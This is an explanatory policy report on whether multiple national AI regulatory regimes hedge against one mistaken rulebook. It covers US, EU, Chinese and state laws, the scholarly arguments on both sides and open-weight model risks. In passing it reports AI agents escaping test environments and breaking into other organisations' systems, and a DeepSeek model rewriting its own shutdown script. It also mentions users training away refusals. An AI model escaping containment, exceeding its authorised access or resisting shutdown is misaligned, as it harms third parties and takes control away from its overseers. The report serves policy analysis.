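# Would several national AI regimes protect against one mistaken AI rulebook?

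## What would it mean for an AI rulebook to be wrong?

No single body regulates artificial intelligence worldwide. The European Union, China and some US states place different requirements on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Some officials and scholars see these differences as a burden that governments should remove. Others see them as a kind of insurance, since any one set of rules may turn out to be mistaken.

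The United States has been having a version of this argument domestically. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country needs "One Rulebook" for AI. He added that American leadership "won't last long" if 50 states, "many of them bad actors", take part in rules and approvals (MLex, *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

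A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so Trump relied on pressure. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds onerous and to make states with those laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Congress had already declined twice to pass such a measure, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports. The framework the White House later proposed was still not law in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

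Trump's main reason for seeking to limit state AI regulation was the burden of dealing with many authorities. "Frankly, you can have disapproval too, but it's one source," he said at the signing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). That argument applies whether the one source decides wisely or badly. But in the order, he also objects that some state laws are mistaken. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he thinks may push models into giving false answers. If he is right, Colorado has made an error that the other 49 states can avoid, and a national standard with the same clause would have spread it to all of them. If he is wrong and the law is a good one, a national standard that forbids such laws would take it away from Colorado and keep every other state from copying it.

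A regime is the AI rules of one jurisdiction (a country, the EU or a US state) together with the bodies that enforce them. A rulebook is a set of AI rules that binds every developer within its reach, and a single rulebook is one that binds all developers. Harmonisation means bringing the rules of different jurisdictions into line. Regulatory diversity means that several regimes have rules that differ in substance, not only in wording. Two states that copy the same statute have two regimes but almost no diversity. Whether a rulebook counts as single also depends on the area considered, since Trump's national standard would be a single rulebook for Americans but one regime among several worldwide.

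### Three kinds of error

A rule on AI can be wrong by allowing conduct it should stop or by stopping conduct it should allow. The first error is a false permission. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, left the environment meant to hold them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its model development. Breaking into computers was already a crime, but American federal rules did not require anyone to show beforehand that the agents could not get out.

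The nearest thing to such a duty was an order that Trump had issued earlier in the summer. It invited developers to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but participation was voluntary and the order gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Even a compulsory review of launches might have come too late, because a rule that applies only at release does not cover what happens during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says that the incidents OpenAI and Meta disclosed occurred in testing, and counts four more cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

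A false refusal is the opposite error, in which a rule stops something it should have allowed. Italy may have made this error at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and controls. Whether the order was an error depends on how serious one thinks the privacy defects were. If they were minor, Italians lost a useful tool for a month and gained little. Such errors are harder to notice than break-ins because nobody records the work people would have done with the missing tool.

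A rule can also aim at the wrong thing. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich write that officials in the early days of the railways worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. They cite no source, so it is safer to treat the story as an illustration than as history.

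It is still a good illustration. A speed limit based on that fear would make both of the other errors at once, by stopping fast trains with sound boilers and allowing slow trains with bad ones. Adjusting the limit wouldn't help, because boilers would burst at ten miles an hour as well as at forty. Officials might even have thought the limit was a success because no passengers suffocated.

An AI rulebook would be wrong in the same way if it regulated what chatbots say when the danger lay in what agents do. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser say critics write most about biased and invented answers, then ask whether these are the most important problems AI can cause. A model could pass every test of its answers and still break into another company's servers. The officials in the railway story presumably thought they were looking at the main risk, and no one can settle in advance whether today's rules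 contain the same mistake.

A government with few AI rules, or none, can still be wrong. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the advice to wait until the dangers are clearer, because inaction is itself a decision and shapes what follows. In this report's terms, a government without rules has permitted everything, and any of those permissions can be mistaken. A "minimally burdensome" standard can also be wrong. It lowers the chance of false refusals but raises the chance of false permissions, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

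### Where the harm goes, and whether anyone can undo it

How much harm a mistaken rule does depends partly on where the harm falls. Some harm is contained within the jurisdiction whose rule allowed it, but cross-border harm reaches people who had no say in the rule. Italy's decision about ChatGPT had drawbacks for Italians but didn't affect people in France or Germany. A break-in at Hugging Face can affect developers in many countries because they keep their models and data there.

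The other question is whether correcting the rule also repairs the damage. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call it a fallacy to think that governments have only one shot at regulating AI, because people make regulations and can change them when they know more. They concede that this is hard in practice, since agreement is difficult to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability. They are surely right that rules can be changed, but changing a rule does not necessarily undo the harm. A failure is irreversible if its damage remains after the rule is corrected. Suppose a government lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, which are the numbers needed to run it. The government can forbid the next publication, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

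Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from whether it crosses borders. If a hospital system in one country uses an AI tool that misjudges which patients are urgent, some may die, which no later rule can reverse. But the harm stays in that country, and other countries can read the inquiry and refuse the tool. A faulty model that a company sells worldwide from its own servers does harm across borders, but much of it may be reversible because the company can withdraw the model everywhere in an afternoon.

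The hard case is harm that spreads across borders and can't be undone. The usual examples are an engineered disease built with a model's help and AI systems that people can no longer control. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written about "self-sovereign" agents that would earn money and buy their own computing power. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nobody has seen a failure on that scale, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Much of the dispute over whether to have one rulebook or many is about how much weight to give this case. If every AI harm were contained and reversible, few people would object to letting each country try its own rules.

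### The main regimes in December 2026

The EU has the most demanding general law. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Article 53 generally requires developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines mainly by the computing power used in training. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft and intrusion.

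Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing such a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so on one reading the Act does not cover incidents like those of summer 2026.

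China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A company must use lawfully obtained training data and keep its output consistent with the law and with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, in practice before launch. Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that its developer keeps for research or internal use and never offers to the Chinese public.

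California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and protect employee whistleblowers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours and creates an oversight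 office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

At the federal level the main instrument is a set of promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control:

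- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
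- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty, as Mascellino notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Those who welcomed it differed widely on what it meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

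The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline breaks its promise but no law. The accord is barely part of a regime under the definition given earlier, because it has no enforcer and covers only the six companies that signed it. But it is the only one of these arrangements that responds directly to the break-ins of 2026.

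Supporters of regulatory diversity claim that the world is safer with several regimes because any rulebook may be wrong, and with several, not every country would make the same mistake. Opponents claim that when harm crosses borders and cannot be undone, the most permissive regime determines the risk for everyone, so each additional regime adds another chance of disaster.

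## Why might several regimes be safer than one?

The argument for having several regimes is older than the dispute about AI. In June 2012, as governments prepared for a United Nations summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro, many people hoped for one binding agreement to protect the planet. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who had won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, wrote in Project Syndicate that a single agreement would be "a grave mistake". She thought inaction would be disastrous too, but because nobody knew for sure what would work, she preferred many overlapping policies, made by cities, states and nations, which would act as safety nets if one or more failed. Scholars call arrangements with many decision-making centres "polycentric".

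Writers on AI have since made much the same argument, as Roberta Romano of Yale has about banking rules. They tend to give several reasons in one breath, and it helps to pull the reasons apart because each holds only under certain conditions:

- Spreading means that countries with different rules do not all suffer the same error. It works only if the harm is contained.
- Comparison means that differences in results show which rule works better. It needs time to observe the results and act on them.
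- Fallback means that when one rule fails, a tested alternative already exists somewhere else. It needs governments that are free to switch.
- Resistance to capture means that an industry trying to bend the rules has to win in several places. That again requires contained harm, since otherwise one victory may be enough, and it helps if countries can leave a rulebook that serves someone else.

### Spreading the error

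Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Competition in AI Regulation* (2024) that the worst outcome would be rapid convergence on one global set of standards, which would put all the regulatory eggs into a single basket before anyone knows where the industry is going. Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the same image in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), writing that if one institution handles many issues, its failure is more likely to be severe.

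If five governments each write their own AI rule, they probably won't all get it wrong at once. Each is still, on average, just as likely to get it wrong as a world body would be, if it has no more insight. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT cut off users in Italy, but a single European order would have cut off French and German users too.

Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails outright only if all its component institutions break, or stop innovating, at the same time. This is true, but the protection is weaker than it sounds, because one institution can back up another only where they do the same job. Cihon and colleagues are writing about international bodies, which differ in what they cover as well as in their rules. If talks on autonomous weapons collapse, for example, the International Telecommunication Union cannot fill in.

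National regimes do overlap in that sense, since the EU and California both regulate the same few models. But each mainly protects its own people. If an American rule fails, the European one may still be sound, but more than 300 million Americans would be living under the failed rule. If the harm stays contained, that is still much better than everyone living under it. The regimes could also fail together because their makers think alike, which is roughly the worry behind the economist Robin Hanson's argument about worldwide conformity among regulators.

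### Comparing the results

Having several regimes limits the damage from a mistake, and comparing them is supposed to reveal it. Ostrom saw cities learning from one another in this way about pollution. In her account, Los Angeles took decades to control its air, and others, such as Beijing, moved quickly once they saw the benefits. Her view of Beijing was generous, since the city's smog made news around the world the following winter. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, expects American states to learn from one another too. By October 2025, lawmakers in 42 states had introduced 210 bills on private companies' use of AI. *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (Zhang, 2025), a column reprinted by the Dhaka Courier, calls such states laboratories in which policymakers can see what works and discard what doesn't.

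The railway story shows why a comparison between countries can matter more than a long record. If every country had limited train speeds, the limit would have kept looking like a success because no passengers suffocated. A single country without the limit would have shown that passengers can breathe normally at 40 miles an hour.

Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who told that story, argue in *On the Shoulders of Others* that harmonisation is the right strategy once both the ends and the means of regulation are clear enough, because a common rule then saves everyone money. Before that point it is premature and risks "lock-in", where governments get stuck with a framework that is inefficient, aimed at the wrong goal, or both. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger borrow this reasoning from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who distinguished companies that succeed by making a known product more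 cheaply from those that succeed by inventing a new one. Efficiency suits a known product, but invention is hard to plan, so it is better to let people try many things.

This is the most careful version of the case for diversity, because it includes a test for when to harmonise: both the goal and the means of reaching it must be clear. The test is hard to apply. With an engineered disease, for example, the goal of preventing one is clear enough, but people disagree about how to do it.

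According to the summary of Gasser's essay for Foreign Policy, *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, experimentation is the right strategy only as long as regulators can learn from one another. In the essay, Gasser also concedes that regulatory diversity raises transaction costs.

It is also hard to tell from the results which rules work better. Howell offers broadband as the clearest case where competing rules revealed this. The EU made network owners open their lines to rivals and treat all traffic equally, and it got less and later investment in new fixed lines than the United States. The rules may have caused this, but Europe and America also differ in population density and in the networks they started with. Investment is only one measure, and a subscriber might care more about the monthly bill. AI regimes will be even harder to compare because they are so young.

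Comparing regimes also tends to reduce the diversity that the comparison depends on. Howell expects one set of rules to prove itself and then become law, which is sensible, but everyone would then again depend on a single set of rules. Zhang goes further and says that patchworks tend to converge anyway, because companies adopt the strictest workable standard everywhere, as carmakers did with California's emission rules. This answers the complaint that 50 sets of rules would be too expensive, but it weakens the claim that separate regimes act as laboratories. If companies converge because one version of a product is cheaper than several, they may do so long before anyone has learned which rule was right.

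All this assumes that a government has time to see another's failure and change course. It is harder to say whether it can learn anything useful from a failure that nobody can undo.

### Having something to fall back on

Suppose a government has learned from the comparison that its rule is bad. If another country has spent three years running a better one, the government can copy a statute that courts have already interpreted, inspectors have been trained to enforce and companies already comply with. If the whole world uses the bad rule, someone has to invent a replacement and then get everyone to agree to it.

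Agreement of that kind is slow. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI goes through several generations of technology in eleven years.

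They also argue that a central body can be brittle. The features that keep it stable can stop it adapting to a problem outside its original mission, so it "might break before it bends". Their example is the International Labour Organisation, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules. A very public failure could also discredit better proposals later. The worst case may be a body that survives but doesn't work, because it takes the place of a better one.

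Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the positive version of this argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution. They want AI governance to resemble the internet, where traffic can take another path if one link fails. They too are concerned more with international forums than with national laws. The analogy leaves out how hard it is to switch laws. A router redirects data in milliseconds, but a legislature answers to constituents, may need years to adopt another country's rule, and may have strong reasons not to. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet's design helped harmful information to spread and that engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

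This argument assumes that governments are free to switch rules, but a government can lose that freedom in several ways. A treaty may bind it. A higher level of government may forbid the change. For example, if a federal law preempted state AI rules, Colorado could not adopt a European rule even after it had succeeded for ten years. Or companies may follow a big market's rules everywhere, so that a small country's own law changes little. Howell fears that the EU's AI Act will have this effect. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, writes in *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that perhaps the greatest danger is that American or European regulators export their rulebook and force the other side to comply.

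The number of regimes does not by itself determine whether this freedom exists. In The Regulatory Review, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want regulators to keep gathering evidence and revising a rule for as long as it is in force, which a single regulator could do. Cihon and colleagues list ways to build in revision, including periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. A single rulebook that expires every three years could be easier to escape than six national laws that lawmakers never revisit.

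### Making the rules harder to capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees or some other special interest. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, considers this side of AI policy neglected, noting that companies as well as countries act strategically to protect their interests. Several regimes might help because different lobbies are strong in different places. According to Rajan, American regulators wait until an industry is large, by which time it can afford to shape the rules, as he thinks crypto companies have done. European regulators step in while the newcomer is small, so incumbents, such as the banks that crypto threatens, have the most influence. The American rules come out too weak and the European ones too strict, so having both could hedge against either mistake.

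*From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI and institutions, gives a more general reason, which is that dispersed "veto points" make a system harder to manipulate from one place. A veto point is a body whose refusal blocks a decision for everyone, and separate regimes usually lack that power. A company facing five independent regimes can persuade one and operate from there, rather than having to persuade all five as it would if each had a veto. To sell a hiring tool in all five countries, it would still need to persuade each regime, but one friendly government may be enough to let it train a model that endangers people in other countries. Diversity therefore protects against capture mainly when the harm stays within one country. It works better against a lobby that wants strict rules imposed on its rivals everywhere than against one that wants permission somewhere.

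Cihon and colleagues give a different reason why capture is a risk with either one regime or several. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But having several bodies gives powerful companies an advantage over small charities, which can't afford to send people to every forum.

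Freedom to switch matters here too, because those who run a rulebook may behave better if members can leave. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, work out when that threat is credible. In their model *m* members, one of whom is the leader, share a fixed cost κ equally. The leader can exploit another member and gain *d* per round. Members may leave only every *L* rounds. At that point the victim notices and leaves with probability α, which raises the leader's own share of the cost from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1). After each round the game continues with probability δ. The leader has no reason to exploit anyone if

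αδ^*L* · κ / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δ^*L*).

The left side reflects what the leader expects to lose from the departure, and the right side what the leader gains before the victim can go. In one example, the loss is 60, the gain is 1, the continuation probability is 0.9 and there is an even chance that the victim notices and leaves. If members can leave after every round, the threat restrains the leader in groups of up to 16. The limit falls to seven if they can leave only every five rounds, or if they can leave every round but do so only one time in ten.

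Countries are not interchangeable, and a global rulebook would be weakened far more if the United States left than if Luxembourg did. The model also concerns abuse, not honest error, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits or a joint walkout could restrain the leader of a larger group. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that the right to leave would be enough to stop those in charge of a worldwide rulebook from abusing it, because any one departure hurts them less in a larger group.

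### What a central body does better

People cite Cihon, Maas and Kemp's paper in favour of having several regimes, but about half of it discusses the disadvantages of fragmentation.

A disadvantage of several regimes is that they may have less political power than one. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable central body, and its treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for the chemicals that were destroying it. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators were trying to reduce, but governments took almost thirty years to amend the protocol.

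Several regimes are also less efficient than one. Each body has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer states and civil society groups can't afford to attend every meeting. Their absence can make it easier for companies to capture a regulator, because companies face less opposition at the meetings these critics miss.

The evidence on policy coordination is mixed. A central body can prevent contradictory mandates, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. Trade agreements eventually merged into the World Trade Organization, but only after decades in which forum shopping (choosing whichever body suits one's interests) and inaction were the norm.

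It is doubtful that governments could create a strong central body at all. Cihon and colleagues expect such a body to face a choice between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They say negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. They think a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a badly designed one that governments cannot get rid of might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies coordinate or conflict. They reach the same mixed conclusion in an abstract of their later version, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020).

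### The failures these authors have in mind

Most of this literature is about errors that a country can survive and correct. Howell worries about lost innovation, and her examples are Meta and Apple holding back AI products from Europe. This kind of false refusal is the easiest to reverse, since Europe can relax its rules and get the products late. The AI laws Zhang lists cover matters such as rent-setting algorithms, voice cloning and therapy chatbots. The conditions mostly hold for harms like these, because the damage stays largely where the rule applies and other states have time to observe the effects.

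Rajan also begins with ordinary harms, such as chatbots that spread falsehoods or discriminate, and thinks society should tolerate some of them early on. In his hopeful scenario, American companies experiment under light rules, meet Europe's stricter ones when they expand abroad, and find cheap ways to comply, which also make their products safer at home. He admits that reality is likely to be messier and that American companies "could cause global harm before European regulators catch up". He does not say why this is a lesser danger than one side exporting its rulebook. His own example of what light regulation can lead to is subprime mortgage securities, whose collapse in 2008 spread beyond America.

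Ostrom is the exception, because climate change does cross borders and she warned that it might bring "catastrophic and perhaps irreversible changes". She wanted universal goals as well as diverse policies, and conceded that the diverse policies had yet to slow the rise in emissions. Her case transfers imperfectly to AI because emissions add up across many sources. A city that cuts its own helps a little whatever other cities do, and one city's bad policy does not ruin the planet, but a single release of an engineered disease could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

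Some later work divides the field along these lines. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article that draws on American federalism, favours many centres of authority for most purposes but international coordination on existential risks. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) finds that a model of overlapping institutions fits the governance of commercial AI reasonably well. Strategic AI, by contrast, is controlled by rival military and intelligence blocs, whose security systems are hardly separate attempts to solve the same problem. Kerry and colleagues are enthusiastic about networks, but they think limits on military AI have to begin with the United States and China because no wider consensus is possible until those two agree.

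Cihon and colleagues raise the catastrophic case themselves, discussing machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They note that no international law clearly covered such machines, and warn that forum shopping could delay or weaken regulation when timing matters most.

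## Why might the most permissive regime decide everyone's fate?

Most of the benefits of having several regimes depend on harm staying inside the jurisdiction that allowed it. Opponents start from harm that spreads. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, puts their point plainly: even if the United States regulated strictly, developers in laxer countries could still build and deploy dangerous systems that affect the whole world. As a numbered argument, it runs like this:

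1. Some AI failures cross borders.
2. One developer under one lax regime can cause such a failure.
3. Nobody can undo the failure by correcting the rule afterwards.
4. So the strictness of the other regimes does not protect the people who live under them.

This is the weakest-regime view, and it depends mostly on its second premise, that a single source is enough to cause the harm. If so, it no longer helps that most governments are careful. Ostrom's case of climate change is different, because no one city can ruin the climate. The third premise makes the harm worse. Without it, people in strict countries would still get hurt, but their governments could press the careless one to change its rule and repair the damage.

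The second premise also assumes that the lax regime has a developer capable of causing the failure, and that nobody outside that regime can stop the failure before it reaches them.

### A technology that destroys by default

The best-known general version of the argument concerns technology as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

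"By default" means as long as the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely: many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilisation that leaves the default condition could therefore draw a black ball and survive.

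One of Bostrom's examples shows why separate states might not be enough. Suppose five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would then probably last only a few years. Every state would have to stop every such team, and it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to fail. A well-run state could still fail if its constitution protected privacy too strongly to allow the necessary monitoring.

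In another example, the government knows the risk and takes it anyway. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but in 1954 their successors expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the earlier calculation had left a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and ten more years of work were needed to find out whether the bomb was safe. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but also feared that Hitler might not. In such a case, one government's caution helps little if a less cautious government goes ahead.

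Bostrom thinks a general solution needs global governance strong enough to bind every state and, against threats from individuals, something close to total surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He presents the hypothesis as one reason to build such powers but declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

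### From gaps between regimes to a worldwide halt

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI but do not call for anything like Bostrom's surveillance. They expect country-by-country regulation to leave some jurisdictions with inadequate rules and others with incompatible ones. People anywhere can access many models online, thieves can make exact copies of a model because it is a digital file, and someone can release a chemical or biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it. Trager and colleagues think regulation may have to cover development as well as deployment, since a trained model is hard to contain.

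However, they do not want one set of rules for everything. Europe, America and China could keep disagreeing about privacy while agreeing on minimum standards for threats to public safety, and an international body would certify that countries meet those standards. Their proposal in effect accepts that the weakest regime can decide everyone's fate when public safety is at stake, and leaves other rules to each country.

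By the same argument, a coalition of careful countries would not be safe from a permissive country outside it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI regulation and restrict their adversaries' access to advanced chips. Ryan (2026) replies in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a catastrophic loss of control "would not distinguish between members and non-members".

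Those who find the argument most convincing want to stop the dangerous work everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The agreement would also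 restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues insist that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If America and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years. These are guesses, but they imply that a strict regime can delay the danger by roughly its developers' lead over their closest rivals outside it. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that brings in the others with benefits and sanctions, and disrupts forbidden projects if those measures fail. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

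### How one regime's error reaches the others

The simplest route is copying, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, whatever the rules in the country where it was made. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the release of a highly capable hacking model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". After release, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or ban a user, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

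Downloaded model weights do not include the safeguards that run on the provider's side. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, recently tested a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Estimates of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones vary with who measures the gap and how. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its findings in *Open-weight models*. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

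| What the test measures | Date | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
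| Various abilities, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, but Epoch's later result is at the upper end of AISI's range. The gap looks wider on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers cannot train on questions they have not seen. If developers elsewhere keep publishing models at this pace, a government that keeps a dangerous model closed can expect a comparable one to be available for download within about four to ten months. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

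Developers may not keep releasing their models' weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping, in a July speech, urged countries both to encourage open source and to "ensure security and controllability". Webster thinks China has not decided how to balance the two. On 3 December DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approval to release the weights of a model cleared for its online service. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with leading closed models and with the strongest model already available for download. The second comparison is sensible, since a release adds little danger if people can already download something equally dangerous. But it could also mean that one careless release anywhere makes the next one easier to justify.

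Harm can also spread through networks without anyone releasing a model. An agent running on its developer's own servers can reach computers in other countries, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines to measure how far models can carry an attack on their own. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.

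Epoch AI reports that by October GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users. This is good evidence that AI-driven harm can cross borders and that one developer's model can be enough to cause it. It is not evidence for the third premise, because people can usually patch a browser or rebuild a network.

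Competitive pressure works differently because it spreads the lax rule itself. Trager and colleagues warned in 2023 that states might weaken their regulations to give their own companies an advantage. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary early access to powerful models may be an example. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy now at the Hoover Institution, writes in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that the order replaced a more ambitious draft, which Trump withdrew because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

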